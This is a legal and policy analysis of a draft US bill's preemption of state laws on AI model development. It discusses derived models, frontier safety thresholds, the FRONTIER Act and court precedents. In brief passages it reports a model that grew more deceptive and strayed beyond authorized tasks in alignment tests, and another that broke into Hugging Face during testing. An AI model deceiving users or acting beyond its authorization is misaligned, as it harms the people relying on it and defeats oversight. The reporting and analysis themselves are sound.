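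An order also covers any model that a developer trains, "in substantial part", on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations (the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer), even if the two models share no weights. This includes distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers. If the Commerce Department suspended a model for helping people build weapons, its developer could not release a smaller model distilled from it.

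The rule on derived models covers only those that a developer makes after receiving the order. A copy distilled a week earlier would not be covered unless the Secretary of Commerce named it too, which the bill expressly allows. The rule on models with modified weights has no such cutoff.

The rule on derived models also brings back the problem of measurement, because the bill gives no method for deciding what counts as a substantial part of the training data. Suppose a developer trains a new model on 10 trillion tokens, of which 100 billion, or 1%, came from the suspended model. If that 1% consists of worked solutions to chemistry problems, it may account for most of the new model's skill in chemistry. A court would do better to ask whether the outputs passed on the dangerous ability than to count tokens. Congress could adopt that test by covering any model whose training on those outputs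 *contributes materially to the capability that the order identifies*.

A broad list works well in an emergency order, because the government has already found one dangerous model and wants to stop its developer from evading the order with a near copy. In section 121, the same list would expressly bar states from specifically regulating quantization, pruning and merging. If Congress wants that result, it could replace "otherwise substantially modifying" with *otherwise modifying* and drop the requirement that a developer set training objectives. If it wants to let states regulate people who strip the safeguards from published models, it could keep the definition of a developer and add to subsection (c) that states may regulate *the modification of a published model to remove or disable its safeguards*. That wording would cover direct edits, adapters and full fine-tunes, and a state would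 not have to prove that the modification was substantial.

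## Deciding whether a model meets safety or capability thresholds

The last act in the definition is "evaluating and deciding", before deployment, whether a model satisfies "applicable safety or capability thresholds for deployment". Large laboratories already make this kind of decision under the documents that GAAIA calls frontier AI frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements they share include when to run tests, when to halt development, and who checks that the company follows its own policy.

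### How a laboratory makes the decision

A laboratory first names a harm, such as an attack on computer networks or the spread of a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, usually a written description of the capabilities a model would need to make that harm much more likely.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) plainly explains the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on July 8. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes what Anthropic committed to in an earlier version of that policy. Google DeepMind added the threshold shown here to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

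| Company | One of its thresholds | What reaching it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance | Stronger safeguards during development and before release |
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help someone make novel chemical or biological weapons | At least "ASL-3" protections: classifier guards, access controls and security controls |
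| Google DeepMind | The model can substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings | A review, before outside launch, of whether the company has made the risk manageable |

Some thresholds place no condition on release. When a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes sabotage, the company describes the model's capabilities and its own monitoring practices, according to GovAI. When a model reaches its threshold for automated research, Anthropic commits to pursue goals from a public roadmap.

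Next the laboratory tests the model, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt. A patient attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. METR found that developers commonly say they intend to avoid underestimating a model in testing, which means giving it enough attempts, tools and time.

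Someone then has to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose the laboratory treats solving half of all such tasks as a warning sign, and the model solves 18 out of 40. That is 45%, but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 60%. Because that range includes 50%, the laboratory would treat the threshold as crossed if it wants proof of safety, but not if it acts only on proof of danger.

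OpenAI took the second approach in August 2026 with an unreleased model called Astra. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. By September 1, after more evaluations, it believed that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

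The laboratory also judges its safeguards. At OpenAI, staff set out the evidence in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk, and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

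Finally, the company releases the model, restricts it or withholds it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, twenty-seven days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. But Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited access to the model's strongest hacking abilities and admitted that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

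Deciding whether models met safety thresholds delayed OpenAI's training and raised its computing costs well before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment. The company's largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI also required new monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the monitoring in place before July did not cover the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023.

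### Two decisions in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Alignment here means behaving as the developer and user intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

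The evidence in that case was observed behavior. Testers can count how often a model deceives a user or exceeds its instructions, but the company still had to decide how often was too often and whether deception in a test predicts deception in ordinary use. This is an example of a *safety* threshold, because the reported problem was the model's behavior rather than a more dangerous skill. OpenAI had earlier released GPT-6 even though the model reached the company's highest *capability* threshold for cybersecurity.

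In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which covers known weapons, according to that model's system card (the safety report published with a model). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the judgment about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

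This decision depended more on inference than the one about GPT-6.1. Evaluators can't responsibly test whether a model helps people build a new biological weapon by having them build one. They have to use safer substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods or harmless tasks that need similar skills, and estimate from the results how much the model would help a real attacker. A low score on a difficult substitute is fairly reassuring, but a high score is hard to interpret because the attacker would still need materials, equipment and practice.

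Anthropic sold the result in two forms, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If their weights are identical, GAAIA would treat the two as one AI model, and a single evaluation would inform both decisions about how to offer it.

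### What "evaluating and deciding" covers

A state might require developers to test every model for its ability to help make weapons and file the scores, but let them release any model regardless of its score. The state would then argue that it regulates only evaluating, while the definition requires both evaluating and deciding. But Insurance Journal (2026) reported that under the draft, states could not require testing before a public release.

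In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court interpreted the word "and" in a sentencing statute. The statute let judges go below a mandatory minimum if a defendant "does not have" three kinds of criminal history, listed with "and" before the last. Pulsifer had two of the three and argued that he would be disqualified only if he had all three. The Court held that any one of them disqualified a defendant. Its main reason was that a defendant with the second and third kinds would always have the first too, so Pulsifer's reading made the first kind redundant.

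Neither reading of GAAIA makes a word redundant, so *Pulsifer* shows only that "and" takes its meaning from context. The context here favors reading the definition to cover evaluation and decision separately. The definition also has an "and" before the last item in its list, and nobody thinks a developer must set objectives, train *and* evaluate before any of those acts counts as development. Even if a court required both evaluation and decision, the definition's general opening words would probably cover a test of whether a model is fit for release. The state would have a better argument that the definition excludes a measurement unrelated to fitness, such as the electricity a model uses per answer.

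In GAAIA, the word "satisfies" is awkward next to "capability thresholds". The sensible reading is that the developer decides whether a model meets the conditions for deployment that its capabilities trigger. OpenAI was describing a danger when it wrote that GPT-6 Astra "meets" the Critical threshold, and if "satisfies" had that meaning, the developer would be deciding whether a model was dangerous enough to deploy. Under the sensible reading, Astra reached a capability threshold and also, in OpenAI's judgment, satisfied the requirements for release.

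That reading brings safeguards into the decision, including some that are not part of the model. In a blog post quoted by Axios, OpenAI said it had trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, added protections against misuse, and set up monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity. The refusal training changed the weights, but OpenAI monitors customers while it runs the service. The post-deployment clause would probably protect a state rule about who may use hacking tools. However, a rule setting how much monitoring the company must have before it may judge the model ready would dictate the pre-release decision.

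The phrase "for deployment" excludes some thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at the Critical level during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, goes further and argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A test for continuing a training run is not a threshold for deployment, but a state law imposing one would still fall within the definition because the definition separately names training.

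It is less clear whether the definition covers thresholds for giving staff access to a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards. If internal use is not deployment, a threshold for staff access falls outside the act the definition lists, and a court would have to rely on the definition's general words.

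Frameworks may also schedule tests after release, as METR notes, but the definition covers only what developers do before release. A state could therefore require a company to retest a chatbot's model every six months while customers are using it, and to decide each time whether to keep offering it.

### Whose thresholds are "applicable"

GAAIA does not identify who sets the "applicable" thresholds. The developer is the most obvious candidate, because the frameworks that section 111 requires must cover risk thresholds, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, and laboratories now write their own.

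Even one company can have more than one set of thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's frontier law and the EU's code of practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently and that only the newer one depends on legal computing thresholds. If "applicable" means legally required, it refers to the newer document. If it means whatever the company applies, it includes both, and probably also the alignment standards that GPT-6.1 failed.

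A federal agency could set thresholds too. Bullock points out that GAAIA would let the Commerce Department regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of safety frameworks. The department might use that power to require a developer to adopt a threshold for biological weapons, but the developer could object that quality rules govern how clearly a framework is written, not where it sets its thresholds. GAAIA's federal AI center would also develop guidelines, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes those as voluntary.

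Most developers have no frontier framework, and the federal government sets no AI thresholds for most of what they build. For example, a bank might release a new fraud model internally once it catches 90% of known frauds. If "applicable" covers only legal requirements, the bank has no applicable threshold, so deciding whether the model meets the 90% mark is not the listed act. If the word also covers standards a company sets for itself, that decision is development whenever the model is for deployment. GAAIA protects developers of any size, which favors the broader reading.

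State thresholds create a circle. Suppose a state forbids the release of any model that scores above 60% on a test of weapons knowledge, and a laboratory claims that section 121 blocks the law:

1. The 60% limit applies to the laboratory, so it is an applicable threshold.
2. Deciding whether the model meets it is therefore development.
3. The state law specifically regulates that decision, so section 121 displaces it.
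4. A displaced law has no force, so the 60% limit no longer applies to the laboratory.
5. Deciding whether the model meets the limit is no longer the listed act, and the reason for displacing the law disappears.

The state would stop at the fifth step and argue that its law survives. A court would almost certainly reject that argument, because courts decide whether federal law displaces a state rule by asking what the rule would require if it were in force. Otherwise, a preemption clause would cancel its own effect whenever it displaced a state rule. The court could also rely on the definition's opening words instead of the word "applicable".

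A narrower meaning of "applicable" would not necessarily help the state. If the word covered only developers' own thresholds and federal ones, the 60% limit would fall outside the listed act, but it would still override the laboratory's decision under its own framework. Congress could settle the question in favor of preemption by replacing "applicable" with *any* and adding *whatever their source*. If it wanted states to keep some power over releases, changing that word would not be enough, and it would need to add an exception in subsection (c) for *state limits on deploying a model with a specified dangerous capability*.

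### Publishing results, reporting incidents and hiring auditors

A developer can test a model and decide to release it without telling anyone. Publishing the results is a separate act, and GAAIA's reporting and audit duties are separate from the framework that covers the release decision.

That separation does not settle whether these acts fall within the definition's general words. For publication, much depends on when the report is due and what it must contain. The post-deployment clause supports a state law that requires a report on launch day, but not one that requires it a month earlier. A state that demands the results of a particular biology test also requires the company to run that test, while a state that asks for a summary of whatever tests the company chose to run does not dictate how the company evaluates its model.

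GAAIA would require incident reports within 15 days of a critical safety incident. These reports usually concern events, not release decisions. Many incidents will happen after deployment, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. Reporting such an event to a regulator doesn't change the weights or determine whether the model is ready. A supporter of preemption could reply that the report still concerns an act of testing and that the company files it before deployment. The state has the stronger argument if *Samantar* limits the general words to acts like the examples.

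An auditor can review a developer's decision without making it. Bullock finds it unclear what happens under GAAIA if an auditor judges a developer's safeguards inadequate, and notes that the developer may not have to do anything meaningful about the auditor's recommendations. If so, the developer still makes the decision. A state that barred release until an auditor approved the model would give the auditor part of that decision, which is much closer to regulating the listed act.

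Anthropic's outside reviews fall between a yearly audit and an approval. In April 2026, the company adopted version 3.2 of its policy, which allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, to request external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The Trust also approves the reviewers. A reviewer may criticize the reasoning behind a release, but the power to request a review does not include the power to stop the release.

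### The same steps as federal duties

The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte filed it in the U.S. House of Representatives, turns the laboratories' practice into legal duties. Section 4(a) requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. Under section 4(a)(2), the framework must include information on how the developer carries out nine activities, several of which match the steps of a release decision.

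| Step | Where the bill deals with it |
|---|---|
| Name the harm | The bill's own definition of catastrophic risk |
| Set a threshold | The developer identifies the risk thresholds it uses |
| Test the model and judge the result | The developer assesses whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk |
| Judge the safeguards | The developer reviews the results of mitigation and uses a third party to assess its effectiveness |
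| Release or withhold | The developer determines whether to deploy the model and whether to use it internally |

The list requires the developer to review the results of "such assessment and such mitigation", but no earlier item requires it to apply any mitigation. The only earlier mention of mitigation is in a reference to best practices "for risk mitigation". California's SB 53 has a separate item on applying mitigations after an assessment. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a framework includes procedures to "mitigate catastrophic risks", so a court could infer the requirement, but Congress would do better to restore the missing item.

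Developers would choose their own thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue within 180 days. Those minimums matter because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. Bullock cites xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices cursorily. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would check each year whether a developer had "substantially complied" with its framework. A laboratory that set its threshold for biological weapons too high for any model to reach could pass this audit.

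For very large frontier developers, the licensed assessors must also judge whether frameworks and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Section 2(1) defines that phrase. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. One way to write the test is

Σ *p<sub>i</sub>B<sub>i</sub>* > Σ *q<sub>j</sub>H<sub>j</sub>*

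where each benefit *B* has a probability *p* and each catastrophic harm *H* has a probability *q*. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $10 billion and the only possible catastrophe would cost $500 billion. If the catastrophe has a 3% chance, the expected harm is $15 billion and the model fails. A filter that cuts the chance to 1% reduces the expected harm to $5 billion. Even if the filter also removes $2 billion of benefits by blocking legitimate work, the model passes, because $8 billion is more than $5 billion.

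The test compares totals, so it can excuse a developer from taking a cheap precaution. Suppose another safeguard would cost $50 million and halve the remaining risk, from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent $2.5 billion in expected harm, but the model passes the test without it. The negligence formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeals court decision, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Under that formula, omitting the safeguard would be negligent.

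The numbers would also be very uncertain, because no test of a new model can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 2% chance. In the example, if the real chance were 2%, the expected harm would be $10 billion and the filtered model would fail. The bill also does not specify whose benefits count, so an assessor would have to decide whether to count the developer's profits as well as better medicines.

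The comparison also leaves out many ordinary harms. To count as a catastrophic risk, a harm must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident of certain kinds. Suppose a model helps criminals commit 10,000 unrelated frauds averaging $200,000 each. The losses total $2 billion, but no single fraud comes near the $1 billion threshold, so the comparison would exclude them all while still counting the model's benefits to honest users in full.

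Section 4 does not prohibit a developer from releasing a model that fails this test. The standard works mainly through the outside assessors, who must evaluate safeguards against it and can lose their licenses if models they verified fail to meet it. An assessor can keep its license by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out.

Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September. By comparison, the FRONTIER Act would give a large developer at least a year after enactment to arrange its first compliance audit.

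Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor hired on time may therefore have to start by assessing the company against its own framework. If the January standards include thresholds for releasing models, they will also raise the question of whether "applicable" in GAAIA covers standards that companies have promised the White House they will follow but that no statute requires them to follow.

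## How courts would read "specifically regulating the development" of a model

A state can still regulate an act that counts as development, because subsection (b) blocks only laws "specifically regulating" development. A court hearing a challenge would use the definition to decide whether the state law governs acts of development, but it would have to look beyond the definition to decide whether the law regulates those acts *specifically* and whether an exception in subsection (c) applies.

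Suppose a state forbids anyone to offer a chatbot whose model was trained on medical records without the patients' consent. Choosing training data is part of development, but the law applies to whoever offers the chatbot. Under a facial test, a judge looks at what the text names and regulates, sees a rule about offering a product, and may well let the law stand. Under a functional test, the judge asks what the law makes people do. Anyone who wants to offer chatbots in that state has to keep those records out of training, so the law in effect regulates development.

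### Between "relating to" and "expressly regulates"

Bullock points out that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles its meaning. He places it between two phrases that courts have already interpreted.

The phrase "relating to" is broader and displaces state laws that refer to the federal subject or have a connection with it. Federal law bars local rules "related to fuel economy standards", and in 2010 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that this law preempted New York City taxi rules that favored hybrids. The city had set no mileage standard, but the court treated "hybrid" as a proxy for one, according to the Second Circuit's *Ass'n of Contracting Plumbers v. City of New York* (2026). If GAAIA barred laws "relating to" model development, a state probably could not even require chatbots to display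 the date on which training ended.

The narrower phrase comes from the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which displaces state laws that "expressly regulate" commercial email. Bullock reads that phrase as a facial test. In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics* (2006), the Fourth Circuit held that the act displaced an Oklahoma statute on false commercial email to the extent that the statute punished immaterial errors. Oklahoma's statute named email, so the dispute was over an exception for laws against deception. The act also preserves state laws "not specific to electronic mail", such as trespass law, even when they make a company change how it sends email. A state defending its law under GAAIA could argue that "specifically" likewise covers only laws that single out model development.

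### A ban on selling meat

Bullock expects courts to apply a functional test. He relies on cases about meat inspection, vehicle emissions, appliance efficiency and trucking, in which courts stopped states from avoiding preemption through clever drafting. He concedes that the federal statutes in those cases have broader preemption clauses than GAAIA does. He concludes that section 121 would probably preempt any law whose main effect is to regulate development, or that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop models, even if its text refers to deployment.

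His main example is the Supreme Court's *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). In 2008 the Humane Society released undercover video of workers at a California slaughterhouse dragging, kicking and shocking sick and disabled cows. The video led to the largest beef recall in U.S. history, and California tightened its law on animals that cannot walk. Slaughterhouses could no longer buy or receive such an animal, butcher it, or sell its meat for people to eat, and they had to euthanize it immediately. A violation could bring a year in jail and a $20,000 fine.

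Federal rules gave slaughterhouses more choice. They could hold a pig that could not walk, provided it had no condition that required an inspector to condemn it, then slaughter it separately and sell whatever meat an inspector approved. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from adding to or departing from federal requirements for a slaughterhouse's "premises, facilities and operations". A meatpackers' association sued. The Ninth Circuit sided with California, reasoning that the state had only decided which animals people could turn into meat. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

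Most of the California law plainly regulated how slaughterhouses handled pigs on their premises. The ban on sales was harder to classify. The Humane Society argued that it applied only after a slaughterhouse had finished its operations, and at most gave the business an incentive to change them. The Court held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" to operate as the rest of the law required. Otherwise, a state could impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that disobeyed, which would "make a mockery" of the preemption clause.

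The Court did not reject sales rules in general. It treated this ban as a means of enforcing the other prohibitions in the same law, and the federal government accepted that the act usually leaves slaughterhouses' commercial sales to the states. The Court also distinguished state bans on slaughtering horses for food, which two appeals courts had upheld. Under a horse ban, no horses arrive at the slaughterhouse, but pigs often lose the ability to walk on the way there or after they arrive, so California was telling the business what to do with animals it already had. Bullock obscures this distinction by describing the law as one about inhumanely raised pigs.

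A state ban on companion chatbots for young children would resemble the horse ban, because companies could comply by leaving that market without changing how they train models. The medical-records law is closer to the pig law, since it defines the forbidden product by how the developer made it. Unlike the meat act, GAAIA has a post-deployment clause that expressly preserves state laws on "offering" AI systems. Read literally, the clause saves the medical-records law and any other training rule that a state rewrites as a ban on offering the resulting system. Most judges would probably try to avoid that outcome, perhaps by holding that a law whose application depends entirely on training is not really about what happens after deployment. But a judge who follows the text closely could answer that the words "Nothing in this section preempts" leave no room for that limit.

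### Rules for buyers and users

States have also tried to regulate buyers. The air-quality district for the Los Angeles area required operators of buses, garbage trucks, airport shuttles and other fleets to choose alternative-fuel or low-emission models when they added or replaced vehicles. The Clean Air Act bars states and localities from enforcing any "standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles". The district argued that "standard" here means a rule that binds manufacturers.

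Eight Supreme Court justices rejected that argument in *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004). They held that a standard describes the vehicle and is still a standard if the government enforces it against the purchaser. They reasoned that a manufacturer's right to sell an approved vehicle means nothing if customers have no right to buy it. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts, saying that federal law probably preempted at least some of the rules.

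By the same reasoning, a state could not save the medical-records law by applying it to hospitals that buy chatbots. It might do better to write the condition into its own purchasing contracts, because the Court left open whether a different test applies to a state's own purchases. The Court also declined to decide whether the Clean Air Act blocks voluntary incentives.

*Engine Manufacturers* helps companies less when a state regulates how an AI product performs. The Clean Air Act's clause protects manufacturers from state standards for a property of the finished vehicle, its emissions, while GAAIA's clause protects a developer's *acts*. A state rule about a deployed product's mistakes may put pressure on the developer, but it does not regulate those acts as directly as an emissions rule regulates emissions.

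The Second Circuit's 2026 decision shows how much a defined term can matter. New York City had effectively banned gas and other fossil-fuel appliances in new residential buildings by limiting carbon dioxide emissions from fuel burned there, and New York State had ordered a similar ban. Trade associations and unions sued under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act (EPCA), which preempts state rules "concerning" an appliance's "energy use". They argued that banning a gas stove sets its energy use to zero.

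The Second Circuit upheld both laws. EPCA defines energy use as a quantity that manufacturers determine through test procedures, so the number is fixed before a stove is installed. New York's laws depended on the *type* of energy an appliance consumed, and officials could enforce them without knowing its tested energy use. The court agreed that states cannot escape preemption by shifting their regulatory focus, and it examined the laws' practical effects as well as their text. The laws survived this largely functional test because they did not affect the subject Congress had defined.

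GAAIA's definition draws a similar line at deployment, and the court's point about enforcement applies well here too. Officials can enforce a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed therapists without knowing how anyone trained the model, but to enforce the medical-records law they need to know what data the model was trained on, because a chatbot's legality under that law depends on it.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reads EPCA differently. In *California Restaurant Association v. City of Berkeley*, first decided in 2023, it held that the act preempted a ban on gas piping in new buildings. It emphasized the words "point of use" in the act's definition of energy use and concluded that Congress was protecting people's ability to use appliances where they install them. K&L Gates' *Fanning the Flames* (2026) notes that this was the only appellate ruling on the question until the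 New York decision. Two days after that decision, a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld a California rule against appliances that emit nitrogen oxides. *Second & Ninth Circuit Federal Preemption Rulings Fragment Building Electrification Legal Landscape* (Showalter and Rasche, 2026) reports that the majority distinguished the Berkeley case because the rule concerned air pollution rather than energy use.

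Bullock counts EPCA among the statutes that courts have read functionally, which is still fair, but cases under the act can now be cited for either side. Barclay Damon's *Petition for Rehearing Denied by Second Circuit* (2026) reports that the Second Circuit declined to rehear its case in August and that appeals in the Fourth and D.C. Circuits raise the same issue. A similar split over section 121 could last as long as the section does. California and New York are in different circuits, so the same federal text could leave one state with more power than the other.

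### What the word "model" removes

Neil Chilson replied to Bullock in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, published in the newsletter *Getting Out of Control*. He objects that Bullock repeatedly writes "AI development" when the regulated activity is AI *model* development. The draft uses the word "model" in section 121's title, its findings, its ban on state laws and its definitions.

The word narrows the ban considerably. For example, a state could still require designers of hiring tools to let rejected applicants request human review, because that changes the system and not the weights. Chilson is right that Bullock's shorthand makes the preemption sound broader than the text does.

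But restoring the word "model" does not defeat Bullock's functional test, which would then cover laws that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop a model. Retraining is model development on any reading. Chilson partly accepts this, writing that Bullock's analysis of precedent "could be entirely correct and still not matter much" because few state laws have that effect. On this point, they disagree about how many laws the test would reach.

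A law that mentions only how software is used can still force a vendor to retrain or replace its model. Suppose a state bars stores from using face-matching software to spot known shoplifters if it makes too many false matches or misses too many real ones for customers of any skin tone. A vendor can reduce false matches by requiring a higher similarity score, but the software will then miss more real matches. Staff can review the matches it reports but not the ones it misses. If the model is poor at recognizing customers with some skin tones, the vendor has to retrain it or use another model.

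The state can't rely on the word "model" here, but it might be able to rely on "specifically." Chilson doubts that a court would find that a law about AI systems "specifically" regulates model development just because complying requires changes to the model. The draft partly supports his reading. According to the text published by Rep. Obernolte's office (2026), section 121's stated purpose is to preempt state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, and a legislature that limits errors in stores is targeting the errors rather than model development. The meat act's clause had no comparable word, and "specifically" would add nothing if section 121 covered everything that a functional reading of "regulating" would cover.

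Bullock's test also produces uneven results. A vendor with an accurate model could obey the face-matching law without doing anything, while a competitor would have to retrain. The law would then regulate development only for the competitor, and this result could change as filters and models improved. A court could handle this by blocking only some applications of a law, as the Supreme Court did for pig slaughterhouses, but it would need expert evidence about each product.

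Still, "specifically" does not have to mean "expressly". If courts looked only at what a law regulates on its face, a state could dictate training by banning the sale of models trained any other way. Chilson agrees with Bullock that courts would disapprove of attempts to word a law around preemption, but he argues that a state isn't evading preemption when it follows the draft's design and regulates deployment and use. That argument is persuasive for the face-matching law but not for the medical-records law, under which a chatbot's legality depends only on how someone trained its model.

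An intermediate test would ask whether the state law's application depends on how the developer made the model:

| State law | Does the text regulate development? | Can some companies comply only by changing development? | Does the law depend on how the developer made the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers may not train on medical records without consent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody may offer a chatbot whose model learned from such records | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
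| Stores may not use face-matching software with too many errors of either kind | No | Yes | No |
| A chatbot may not claim to be a licensed therapist | No | Probably not | No |

The last column gives the most plausible reading of section 121. It gives "specifically" some effect and blocks the simplest form of evasion. It also leaves states the power to regulate how products behave in use, which seems to be the purpose of the post-deployment clause. No court has adopted this test for GAAIA's phrase, and a judge who gave more weight to *National Meat* could decide the face-matching case the other way.

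### Laws of general applicability

GAAIA also preserves state laws "of general applicability", which *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes as laws that apply to AI only incidentally, in the same way as they apply to other technologies. For example, a state could require every business to get a patient's consent before using medical records for a new purpose. This requirement would limit training as much as the medical-records law does, but the exception would almost certainly preserve it, because the requirement also covers advertisers, insurers and researchers who never train a model.

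It is unclear exactly which laws the exception covers. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, gives California's SB 53 as an easy case because it imposes duties specifically on AI companies. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is a harder case. Its text is general, since it forbids copying an artist's voice by any technological means, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made such copying much more accurate. Bullock also mentions laws that were not written with AI in mind but burden AI more than other technologies. He found little case law to help courts classify either kind of law.

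The ELVIS problem was more serious under the 2025 moratorium, which was not limited to model development. Under GAAIA, a state could also defend a law against copying voices on the ground that people usually copy a voice with a finished product. Laws that cover training itself would be harder cases. Suppose a state requires consent before a company uses medical records for "model training, marketing or actuarial analysis". The law covers several industries but also names training. GAAIA does not specify how many other activities a law must cover to count as general, or whether naming AI disqualifies it.

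Supporters of a functional test can also cite the exception. A general law seldom names model development, so under a purely facial test it would seldom need the exception. If the drafters thought general laws needed it, they may have expected subsection (b) to reach some laws because of their effects. This argument deserves only modest weight, because legislators often add exceptions for reassurance. The Second Circuit rejected a similar inference in the appliance case, quoting the Supreme Court's warning that exceptions do not by themselves define the scope of a rule.

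The same subsection protects any remedy "existing under the common law" of a state. A jury could therefore award damages against a company that trained a model negligently, and the company might retrain the model to avoid paying again. Section 121 allows that pressure on development when it comes from ordinary tort law. But the word "existing" leaves some doubt about whether the protection covers a new kind of claim that a state court first recognizes after enactment. A legislature that wrote the same negligence rule into a statute only for AI models could not rely on this protection.

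### The presumption against preemption

Courts have traditionally presumed that Congress did not mean to displace state powers over matters such as health and safety unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". This presumption has helped states defend their laws. In *Engine Manufacturers*, Justice Souter relied on it in dissent, but the majority decided the case without it and noted that not all the justices accepted its use in determining the scope of preemption.

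The presumption against preemption is now of little help to states when Congress preempts state law expressly. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court said that where a statute contains an express preemption clause, it would apply no presumption and would look to the clause's plain wording instead. Section 121(b) is such a clause. The Second Circuit took the same approach to EPCA in 2026, and New York still won. A state can therefore win without the presumption, but it needs an argument based on the words "specifically", "model" and "development", and cannot expect to win just because those words are unclear.

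Congress could restore the advantage by writing it into the statute. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), Anthropic has argued that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". Such a rule would help a state most with a law like the face-matching law, where both readings of "specifically" are reasonable, but it would not help with a law that explicitly restricts which records developers may train on.

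## Which state laws the definition would reach

Readers of section 121 disagree about which existing state laws it would block. Bullock reports that a few commentators expect it to displace only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. He thinks it would also displace Texas's TRAIGA, Colorado's law on automated decisions, California's law on training data, and some of California's privacy regulations. He argues that if the sponsors mean to displace only the three frontier laws, amending the draft to specify this would lead most of its critics in AI safety, and probably some child safety advocates, to support it or become neutral.

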